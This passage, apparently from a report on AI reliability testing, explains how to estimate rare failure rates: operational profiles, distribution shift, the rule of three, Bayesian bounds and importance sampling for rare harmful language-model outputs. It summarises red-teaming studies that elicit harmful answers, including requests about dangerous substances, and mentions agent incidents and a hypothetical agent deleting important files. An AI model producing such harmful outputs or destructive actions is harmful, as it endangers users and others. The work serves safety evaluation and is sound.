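One user would wait 5,000 years on average for such a fault to cause a failure. Among 10,000 users, it would cause about two failures a year. In a chatbot with 100 million users, a fault that rare would cause about 55 failures a day, so the company could see the problem daily even though almost none of its users ever would.

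Testers therefore choose inputs differently depending on whether they want to remove faults or measure how often failures occur. To find faults, they choose inputs that seem likely to cause trouble, which Zhao calls debug testing. In acceptance testing, they draw inputs from the operational profile and check whether the failure rate is low enough. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, where an instructor makes a learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to a driving test, where an examiner wants to know how the learner will drive on ordinary roads.

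The share of failures in fault-finding tests is usually much higher than in ordinary use, because the testers picked hard cases. They can still estimate the rate in use if they know how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose difficult requests make up 2% of use, but testers devote 500 of their 1,000 tests to them. The system fails 50 of the difficult tests and one of the 500 ordinary ones. The raw failure rate is 5.1%, but the estimated rate in use is

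0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.2% ≈ 0.4%.

This method, known as importance sampling, also gives testers more information about difficult requests than a random sample would, since a random sample would contain only about 20 of them. But it can't correct for leaving out a kind of request entirely.

The number of faults found before release is a poor guide to reliability too. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe data from two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all of the faults that testers found before release were in modules that had almost no faults in operation. Testers may have examined those modules thoroughly and engineers may have fixed the faults, but the study had no data on testing effort. *Software Metrics Programs* raises another possible explanation, that customers seldom used some modules. Similarly, if a developer reports finding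 and fixing 500 harmful behaviours in a new model, the model may be unusually bad or the testers unusually good.

Public benchmarks fall between fault-finding and acceptance tests. Like fault-finding tests, they often use difficult questions, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. But developers usually report the result as a percentage, which makes it look like an acceptance test result. A model that scores 60% on a hard science benchmark might fail on only 1% of a secretary's requests. Benchmark scores can also overstate reliability, for example if the questions are tidier than real requests or the model has seen the answers during training. Zhao accepts that a benchmark can support a reliability claim, provided that someone defines failure, justifies the link between its questions and actual use, and calculates the uncertainty.

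### Different wordings of the same task

Even an accurate list of tasks may not show the different ways people phrase them. A calculator gives the same answer to "17+25" with or without spaces around the plus sign, but a language model may not. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B changed by up to 76 percentage points when details of a prompt's format, such as spacing and punctuation, changed but its meaning did not. The prompts contained a few worked examples. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and newer models may be less sensitive.

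A gap of 76 points is also the largest found, and it is a poor measure of how often users run into the problem, which depends on the formats they use. Suppose 95% of users type a question as plain text, and the model fails on 2% of these questions. The other 5% paste the same question from a spreadsheet, and the model fails half the time. The overall failure rate is 4.4%, more than double what a tester who used only plain text would report.

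Zhao recommends estimating how often each version of a task occurs, using sources such as users' past edits. Having another model generate paraphrases is easier, but real users may not write that way, and some paraphrases change the question. If testers draw their inputs at random from real requests, the sample already includes this variation, so they should not allow for it again.

### When use differs from the test

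Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a system and the data it later receives. A well-known medical example involves a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an American company that makes hospital records software, supplies the model to hospitals. Epic developed it with data from three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where random guessing would score 0.5.

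Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of only 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct.

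The gap may have arisen because the Michigan patients were different or because staff recorded their condition differently. Epic and the Michigan researchers may also have defined sepsis differently, in which case part of the gap comes from the oracle. Whatever the cause, hospitals that relied on Epic's figure could have expected far better warnings than the Michigan patients got.

A hospital can adjust a model's failure rate for some shifts without retesting the model. If the only difference is that it has more elderly patients, and the developer has measured the failure rate for each age group, the hospital can recalculate the overall rate with its own mix of patients. But suppose the model treats an order for a certain blood test as a warning sign, because doctors at the original hospitals ordered it only when they suspected sepsis. At a hospital that orders the test for everyone, the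 order is a much weaker sign of sepsis. The old failure rates no longer apply to any age group, and the hospital has to test the model on its own records.

The same problem arises when developers test language models on old conversations. WildChat is a public collection of chats that users volunteered to share. OpenAI suspected that these chats underrepresent sensitive uses, and that people's use of AI has changed considerably since. To check, it had each of five models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new final reply to about 100,000 of the conversations. It graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour and safety problem and compared the results with those from recent private traffic. If the same model, graded the same way, fails at different rates on the two sets, the difference comes from the conversations.

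### Each figure belongs to one configuration

A reliability figure applies to the configuration the testers used. For a language model service, Zhao includes in this configuration the model's weights, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the settings that control text generation, the documents it can search, its filters, and the rules that route requests to different models. Changing any of them can change the failure rate, even if the product keeps its name. Zhao cites Chen and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart.

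An update can make a model better on average and worse for some of its users. Suppose a model fails on 10% of tasks. An update fixes half of those failures but causes new ones on another 2% of all tasks, which the model used to complete. The overall failure rate falls to 7%, but a customer who mainly uses the model for the newly failing tasks will find that it now fails at most of their work.

Failures can also increase when the model stays the same. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, so a technician who trusts it does the wrong thing. The system has failed even though no single component has obviously broken. People who find that an assistant handles simple tasks well may also start giving it harder ones.

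Agents that keep a memory between tasks are even harder to assess. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' method assumes that every task starts in a new chat, so that earlier tasks cannot affect later ones. An agent with a memory may act on a mistaken note it saved weeks ago, and after a month of use it may behave differently than it did when it was new and being tested. For systems that modify themselves, Pan and colleagues recommend treating each lasting change as a new version that needs its own tests.

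Even if OpenAI published the number of agent runs in June 2026, the resulting rate for its incidents would also describe only the models and controls of that month. The company has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and strengthened its security. One of the June incidents involved a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, which OpenAI had replaced as its flagship by October.

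Repeating every test after every small change would be expensive. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting each change and retesting the parts it affects. Zhao suggests light monitoring between larger rounds of testing, with a review date and a list of changes that require an earlier review.

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor replaces the weights | The whole acceptance test |
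| Prompt, tool, filter or documents | An airline adds a tool for issuing refunds | Tests of every task the change could affect, plus a sample of the others |
| Users or their tasks | A legal department starts using an office assistant | The calculation with the new mix, plus tests of any new kinds of task |
| Judge or scoring rules | A newer model takes over the grading | The scoring of stored outputs and the check of the judge's error rates |
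| No known change | The review date arrives, or staff start correcting the system more often | A small test on recent inputs |

The second row requires some judgement because a small edit can have wide effects. For instance, an instruction to keep answers short might lead a model to leave out warnings in tasks unrelated to the reason for the edit. Sampling tasks that should not have changed helps to catch such effects.

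Customers who use a model over the internet may not know when the vendor has changed it. They can rerun a fixed set of test cases every week and look for a rise in failures. This can reveal a change in the model, but they also need to check a fresh sample of real requests to detect a change in what users ask.

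## How much testing supports a given failure rate

Suppose testers have defined failure, drawn 1,000 tasks from the operational profile and run them on one configuration without seeing a failure. The true failure rate could still be 1 in 5,000, because a system with that rate would complete 1,000 tasks without failing 82% of the time. The rate is very unlikely to be 1 in 100, because the system would then almost certainly have failed at least once. A test with no failures therefore puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and the limit falls as the number of failure-free tasks grows.

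### The rule of three

If a system fails on each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound at 95% is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%. In general,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − confidence,

and taking logarithms gives the number of clean tests that testers need to show that the rate is below p:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p).

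For a small failure rate p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the number of clean tests n needed for 95% confidence is about 3/p. Equivalently, n clean tests bound the failure rate at about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand clean tests bound the rate at about 0.3%. A vendor that claims fewer than one failure in 100,000 tasks needs about 300,000 clean tests to support the claim with 95% confidence, or 460,000 for 99%.

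95% confidence means that a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A system that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

| Tests, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
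| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports that practitioners are often advised to build test suites of 10 to 50 cases. A suite of that size can reveal common kinds of failure, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. None of the 100 discharge summaries in the hospital pilot was likely to cause severe harm, yet that result is compatible with a true rate of 3%.

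AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers across all 520. Even the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has only 2,100 items, and a model that passes all of them can be shown only to have a failure rate below 0.14%. But Kaur also argues against dismissing these tests, because 299 prompts with no harmful answers are enough to show that a harm rate is below 1%.

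If one failure occurs, the calculation must include the probability of exactly one failure. The bound is then the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

which gives n ≈ 4.74/p. Further failures add further terms. The right-hand column below comes from *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and uses a much looser target.

| Failures seen | Tests to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 (95% confidence) | Tests to show a rate below 5% (90% confidence) |
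|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 45 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 77 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 105 |
| 3 | 775,000 | 132 |

Comparing two models takes more tests than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that a developer must run about 3,700 prompts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### The same rule for hours

For a system that runs continuously with a constant failure rate λ, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives T ≈ 3/λ. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the result for the levels in IEC 61508. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 300,000 failure-free hours at 95% confidence, and showing one below 10⁻⁸ takes 300 million. For aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same rule gives three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Testers can add up hours from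 many copies of a system, as disk makers do.

Ladkin and Littlewood attach strict conditions to these numbers. Future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, the chance of failure must stay constant, nothing may carry over from one run to the next, and the testers must have detected every failure. In one of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Years of failure-free operation with GPS available would not have revealed this dependence.

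### Butler and Finelli's life tests

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, asked in 1993 how long such tests would take for software that lives depend on. They considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so if n copies run at once, the first failure should occur after an average of 10¹⁰/n hours.

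| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even 114 years of testing is too short to show reliably whether a system meets the target. If testers stop at the first failure and set the pass mark to reject only 5% of systems that meet the target, they would still accept a system that fails ten times as often as the target allows more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts the chance of accepting that system to about 1%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

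### Why fixing faults does not shorten the wait

Developers usually fix the faults that testing reveals. A reliability growth model uses the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable the program has become after the latest fix. In principle, this could save time because testers would not have to start counting from zero with each new version.

Butler and Finelli tried the approach on data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix, on 0.26% after its third and on 0.077% after its sixth. On average, each fix divided the failure rate by about four. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs a second, the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimated wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These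 estimates assume that a trend fitted to a few faults continues over many more, and down to failure rates nobody has observed.

Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later testing finds fewer faults, and removing each one helps less. In their example, a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 time units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. This less than fourfold improvement took nearly twelve times as much total testing.

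A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, as an update to a language model can. Most growth models don't account for this.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a period without failures says about the next period. They used Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with the observer's prior beliefs. For an observer who begins with no useful knowledge about the failure rate, they found that after t₀ hours without a failure,

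P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, such an observer should be 99% confident that the next ten hours will also be free of failures, but only 50% confident about the next 1,000. To be 50% confident of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first need to see a billion hours without one.

An observer can be more confident only by starting with stronger beliefs. If a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing and a tester concludes that it will probably run for a million, nearly all of that confidence came from something other than the test. The developer's record could be one source, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that it adds little. If a method has produced n products and all met the target, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes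 out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target.

They suggested designing the wider system so that it doesn't depend on such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that their message still held and that some targets had become harder. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than that for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much testers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can feasibly collect.

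### Rare demands and cheap copies

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception to their pessimism, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can test quickly. The expected time to find a failure is

test time = (time per test × inputs per mission) / allowed probability of failure per mission.

With the same target of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission and a tenth of a second per test, the results vary enormously.

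| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They thought this was too optimistic for most real systems. A system that receives fewer inputs usually spends longer on each, and testers also need time to check each answer.

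The exception can apply to AI models because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a task takes two minutes, 1,000 copies can complete 300,000 tasks in ten hours. Suppose a factory uses an AI system once a month and wants fewer than one failure in 1,000 years. That is 12,000 uses, so 36,000 clean tests would support the claim. A chatbot that holds 10 million conversations a day would need about 11 billion clean tests to support a claim of fewer than one failure a year. At one cent per test, this would cost $110 million.

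Even a feasible number of tests needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether each result is correct. If an expert takes five minutes to check each of 300,000 results, the checking takes 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. An automatic checker is much faster, but clean results then limit only the rate of failures it can detect. With a checker that catches 80% of failures, 300,000 clean results support a claim of 1 in 80,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts had shifted to the oracle and the equipment that runs the tests.

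The 1,000 copies can share the same weights because the claim is about that one model, but the tasks must be independent draws from its intended use. Few organisations have 300,000 different real tasks with known answers, so they may have to generate most of them from templates or with another model. If the simulated environment leaves out a condition that occurs in real use, no copy will be tested under it.

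### When tests resemble one another

A test set with ten paraphrases of each request contains less information than one with ten times as many separate requests. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0, tests in the same group are no more alike than any others. If it is 1, they all pass or all fail together. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur's example has groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, which gives a design effect of 3.4 and leaves 29% of the nominal sample.

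Suppose 1,000 tests without a failure consist of 100 requests with ten paraphrases each, and the correlation within each group, ρ, is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the effective sample size is 182, and the rule of three gives a bound of 1.6% instead of the 0.3% for independent tests. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in the rule of three is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from group to group. That model gives a bound of about 1.0% here, still more than three times the bound for independent tests.

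Testers also can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. They can estimate it from an earlier test that had some failures. If there is no such test, the cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count only the 100 requests, which gives a bound of 3%.

Grouping questions by passage has a large effect on the sampling error in some well-known benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) 3.05 times as large. The design effect is therefore about 9, so the questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

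Running the same task repeatedly creates groups too. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate. With M tasks and N runs of each,

variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M,

where the variance within a task is that of a single run. More runs shrink only the second term. If the success rates of different tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, as in an example of Miller's, the variance is 1/12 between tasks and 1/6 within them. In that case, 100 tasks run any number of times never give a more precise estimate than 300 tasks run once.

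Repeated runs can also make a published rate ambiguous. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but counted harmful cases by prompt. The rate per prompt was 1.2%. The rate per response could have been anywhere from 0.24%, if one response to each of the four prompts was harmful, to 1.2%, if all five were.

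### Stopping rules and picking winners

The bounds for clean tests and for tests with one failure are valid only if testers decide beforehand how many tests to run and how many failures to accept. Suppose a vendor plans 300,000 tests, sees one failure, and extends the test to 474,000. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the vendor has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6% chance at the second, for a total of 7.6% instead of 5%. If it kept extending the test after each new failure, it would eventually pass.

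*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee when testers use the results to decide when to stop. Newer methods keep the guarantee. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them through the example of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that the testers hope to reject. Here, that hypothesis is that the failure rate is at least 1 in 100,000. If it is true, the bets are at best fair, so a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Testers can therefore stop as soon as the gambler has $20 and reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence.

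One simple strategy increases the gambler's money by 0.0005% after each clean test and halves it after each failure. With no failures, the money reaches $20 after about 600,000 clean tests, and each failure adds about 139,000 to that number. A fixed plan needs half as many tests when no failures occur, but this strategy lets testers check the results whenever they like. *CELEUS* (2026) applies a more efficient version to language models, choosing the most informative samples to label.

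Testing many versions causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 1%, and gives each the 299 tests that, if all passed, would show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Each version has a 5% chance of passing them all, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. The developer could give the chosen version a fresh set of tests before making any claim, or raise the confidence level for each version to 99.75%, which takes about 600 tests per version. Rerunning the same tests after fixing the failures is not enough, because the developer has tailored the model to those tests.

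Readers can't correct for this if they see only the version that passed, or only the kinds of harm that had no failures. Kaur therefore recommends that developers publish the harm categories, target rates and decision rules before testing. In nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### Error bars on small test sets

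Evaluations that find some failures often report an error bar around the measured rate. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

measured rate ± 1.96 × √(measured rate × (1 − measured rate) / n).

The formula for the interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Miller recommends the theorem for evaluations with many questions. On small test sets, the formula can give absurd results. If a model fails one of 100 tasks, the interval runs from −1% to 3%, though a failure rate can't be negative. If it fails none of 20, the interval is 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 20 tasks are enough to prove the model never fails.

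Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with a known true rate to measure how often such intervals contain it. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend simple Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still gives sensible results near 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16% for no failures in 20 tasks, and from 0.2% to 5.4% for one failure in 100.

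The exact Clopper–Pearson interval uses the same binomial reasoning as the rule of three. Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, in nearly all cases, it contains the true value at least 95% of the time. The Wilson interval usually comes within 2.5 percentage points of that rate but can fall below it. The narrower Wilson interval is reasonable for ranking chatbots, but the exact interval is better for a safety claim because overstating the uncertainty is usually less harmful than understating it.

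None of these formulas accounts for groups of related questions. In simulations with small, grouped test sets, Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for grouping gave unreliable intervals. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

An error bar also depends on what the evaluators want to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always answers the same 90 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly. Its accuracy on the benchmark is 90%, with no uncertainty. If the benchmark questions are a random sample of what a company's employees will ask, the Wilson interval for the model's accuracy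 on all their questions is 83% to 94%.

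## Evidence beyond direct testing

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, and few developers can run that many. To claim a lower rate than their tests support, developers need something more, such as prior knowledge of the system, tests aimed at likely failures, a statistical trend, a simulator or a proof. Each of these adds an assumption that the tests do not check.

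### Conservative Bayesian inference

After a test with few or no failures, a Bayesian result depends heavily on the prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before testing. Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as "I am 99% confident that the system fails on fewer than 0.0005 of demands". Many priors fit that statement, and the analyst uses the one that gives the worst result.

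Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work through this case. Before any testing, the worst prior puts 99% of the belief on a failure rate of exactly 0.0005 and the other 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105,

or 21 times the rate the engineer had in mind, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

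One success rules out a system that always fails, so the worst prior changes as tests accumulate. After 50 clean demands, the 1% does most damage at a failure rate of about 2%, because a system that bad still has a 36% chance of passing 50 tests. A system with a rate of 0.0005 has a 97.5% chance. Weighting each possibility by its chance of passing gives

(0.99 × 0.975 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.36 × 0.02) / (0.99 × 0.975 + 0.01 × 0.36) ≈ 0.00057.

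An observer with no prior knowledge would estimate the chance of failure at about 2% after the same 50 tests, so most of the improvement comes from the engineer's belief.

More clean tests can never bring the figure below 0.0005, because the engineer made no claim about lower rates. Bishop and colleagues show that this limit no longer applies if the engineer also sees some chance that the system has no faults. If the engineer puts that chance at 10% before testing, 10,000 clean demands would justify at least 94% confidence that the system is fault-free. Allowing for that chance can be reasonable for a very simple program that engineers have partly proved correct, but not for a language model, which certainly gives some wrong answers.

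Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to driverless cars. They take the US rate for human drivers, p = 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, and suppose that a company aims for a rate ε that is a hundred times lower. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the company has reached its goal. The worst prior puts θ on ε and the rest just above p. After n miles without a fatality, the assessor can be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver if

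θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n) = 0.95/0.05 = 19.

If θ is 90%, the odds start at 9, so the driving only has to multiply them by 2.1.

| Confidence before road testing that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The ordinary test bound requires 275 million miles, almost the same as for an assessor who starts with 50% confidence. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no road testing at all, so the dispute becomes about the source of that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest counting how many earlier systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults. For a new kind of trained model, there may be few such systems. They argue that their method makes the assumption explicit, whereas a complete prior chosen for mathematical convenience can hide an optimistic one.

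The method also requires more driving after a failure. After one fatality, it takes 3.88 billion miles to show a rate below 4.12 per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible. The worst prior in this case assigns the 90% probability to a nearly perfect car, with a rate of one fatality per 10¹⁵ miles. A fatality in such a car would be extremely unlikely, so observing one shifts most of the belief towards the unsafe alternative.

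Software updates also require more testing. If a company changes a car's software after the car has driven the required 69 million clean miles, an assessor who is 99% confident that the new version is no worse needs to see another 19 million clean miles. An assessor who is only 80% confident needs 170 million, more than if they had ignored the old version and started with 90% confidence in the new one.

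A company can also build confidence while limiting harm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys cars in stages and uses their safe operation so far to predict how safe the next stage will be.

### Importance sampling

The earlier example of importance sampling weighted two groups of requests, difficult and ordinary, by how often each occurs in use. The method can also weight every case separately. As before, P(x) is the probability of case x in ordinary use, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. If Q(x) is the probability of x in the test, the estimate from k test cases is

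failure rate ≈ (1/k) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

A case that is 100 times as common in the test as in ordinary use counts for a hundredth as much.

For language models, the cases can be different answers to the same request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

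To estimate these probabilities with less computation, the researchers altered the model's internal activity so that harmful answers became more common. They then weighted each answer by how much more or less likely it was under the original model than under the altered one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

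They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. For Phi-4, paraphrasing a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised that chance from about one in a million to 19%. The lower figure is less certain, because the 10,000 ordinary samples they used as a check are too few to confirm a probability that small.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on events as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For one group of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for the training of the altered model. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95%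 of repeated runs. But both models tested were small, and the events were simpler than an agent's decision to delete a database.

Importance sampling can miss a type of failure that the testers did not anticipate. Suppose an agent that tidies files deletes something important in 5 of every 100,000 runs. In one of the five it misreads a date, and in the other four it follows a link into the wrong folder. The testers know only about the date error. They alter the model so that it misreads dates in 10% of runs, but the alteration happens to reduce the link error to one in a million runs.

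In 1,000 test runs they see about 100 date errors, each with a weight of 0.0001, and estimate a failure rate of

100 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 1 in 100,000.

The true rate is 0.005%, five times as high as the estimate testers will usually get. The link error has a 99.9% chance of never appearing, and the estimate will look stable if testers repeat the experiment a few times. If the link error appears once, its weight of 40 raises the estimate to 4%, which is 800 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many experiments, but nearly all of them are too low.

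Mathematically, the method requires only that the altered model can produce every output the original can, and this example meets that condition. In practice, every important way of failing must also occur reasonably often in the test. Yang and colleagues use the term under-coverage for cases where one does not.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) draws all samples from the original, unaltered model and allocates more of them to partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event. The method could still miss a failure that gives no early sign.

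### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Importance sampling still requires testers to produce the failure. Extrapolation estimates its probability from a pattern in milder results.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling and extrapolation on very small language models. They estimated the probability that a random input would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities. Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that produced the token. One of their extrapolation methods instead split the model's internal state on each ordinary input into two parts and recombined the parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs then give a million combinations, but the calculation treats the two parts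 as independent.

Importance sampling did better in Wu and Hilton's comparison. However, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which testers would not normally know. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate it.

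Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into more common steps. A one-in-a-million event, for example, could be split into six steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous step has occurred. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but varied more. A safety assessor might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, since an estimate of zero could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

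Other methods have also failed to find very rare events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) used techniques from physics to study unusual outputs of small story-writing models. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with known probabilities, it found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how dangerous the worst request will be when a model receives far more requests than its developer tested. For each test request, they measured the probability that it elicits the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the probability that only about one request in n reaches or exceeds. They assumed that, for large n,

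−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

and estimated c and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose the worst 1 in 100 requests elicit a harmful answer with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst 1 in 1,000 with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its size. If it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in requests, it will be 2.67 at 10,000 requests and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then have a probability of about 1 in 60 of eliciting a harmful answer, although no request in the test came close to that.

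Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the value for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

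Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes little compute but misses the same content in other wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They predicted whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts, and were correct 75% of the time.

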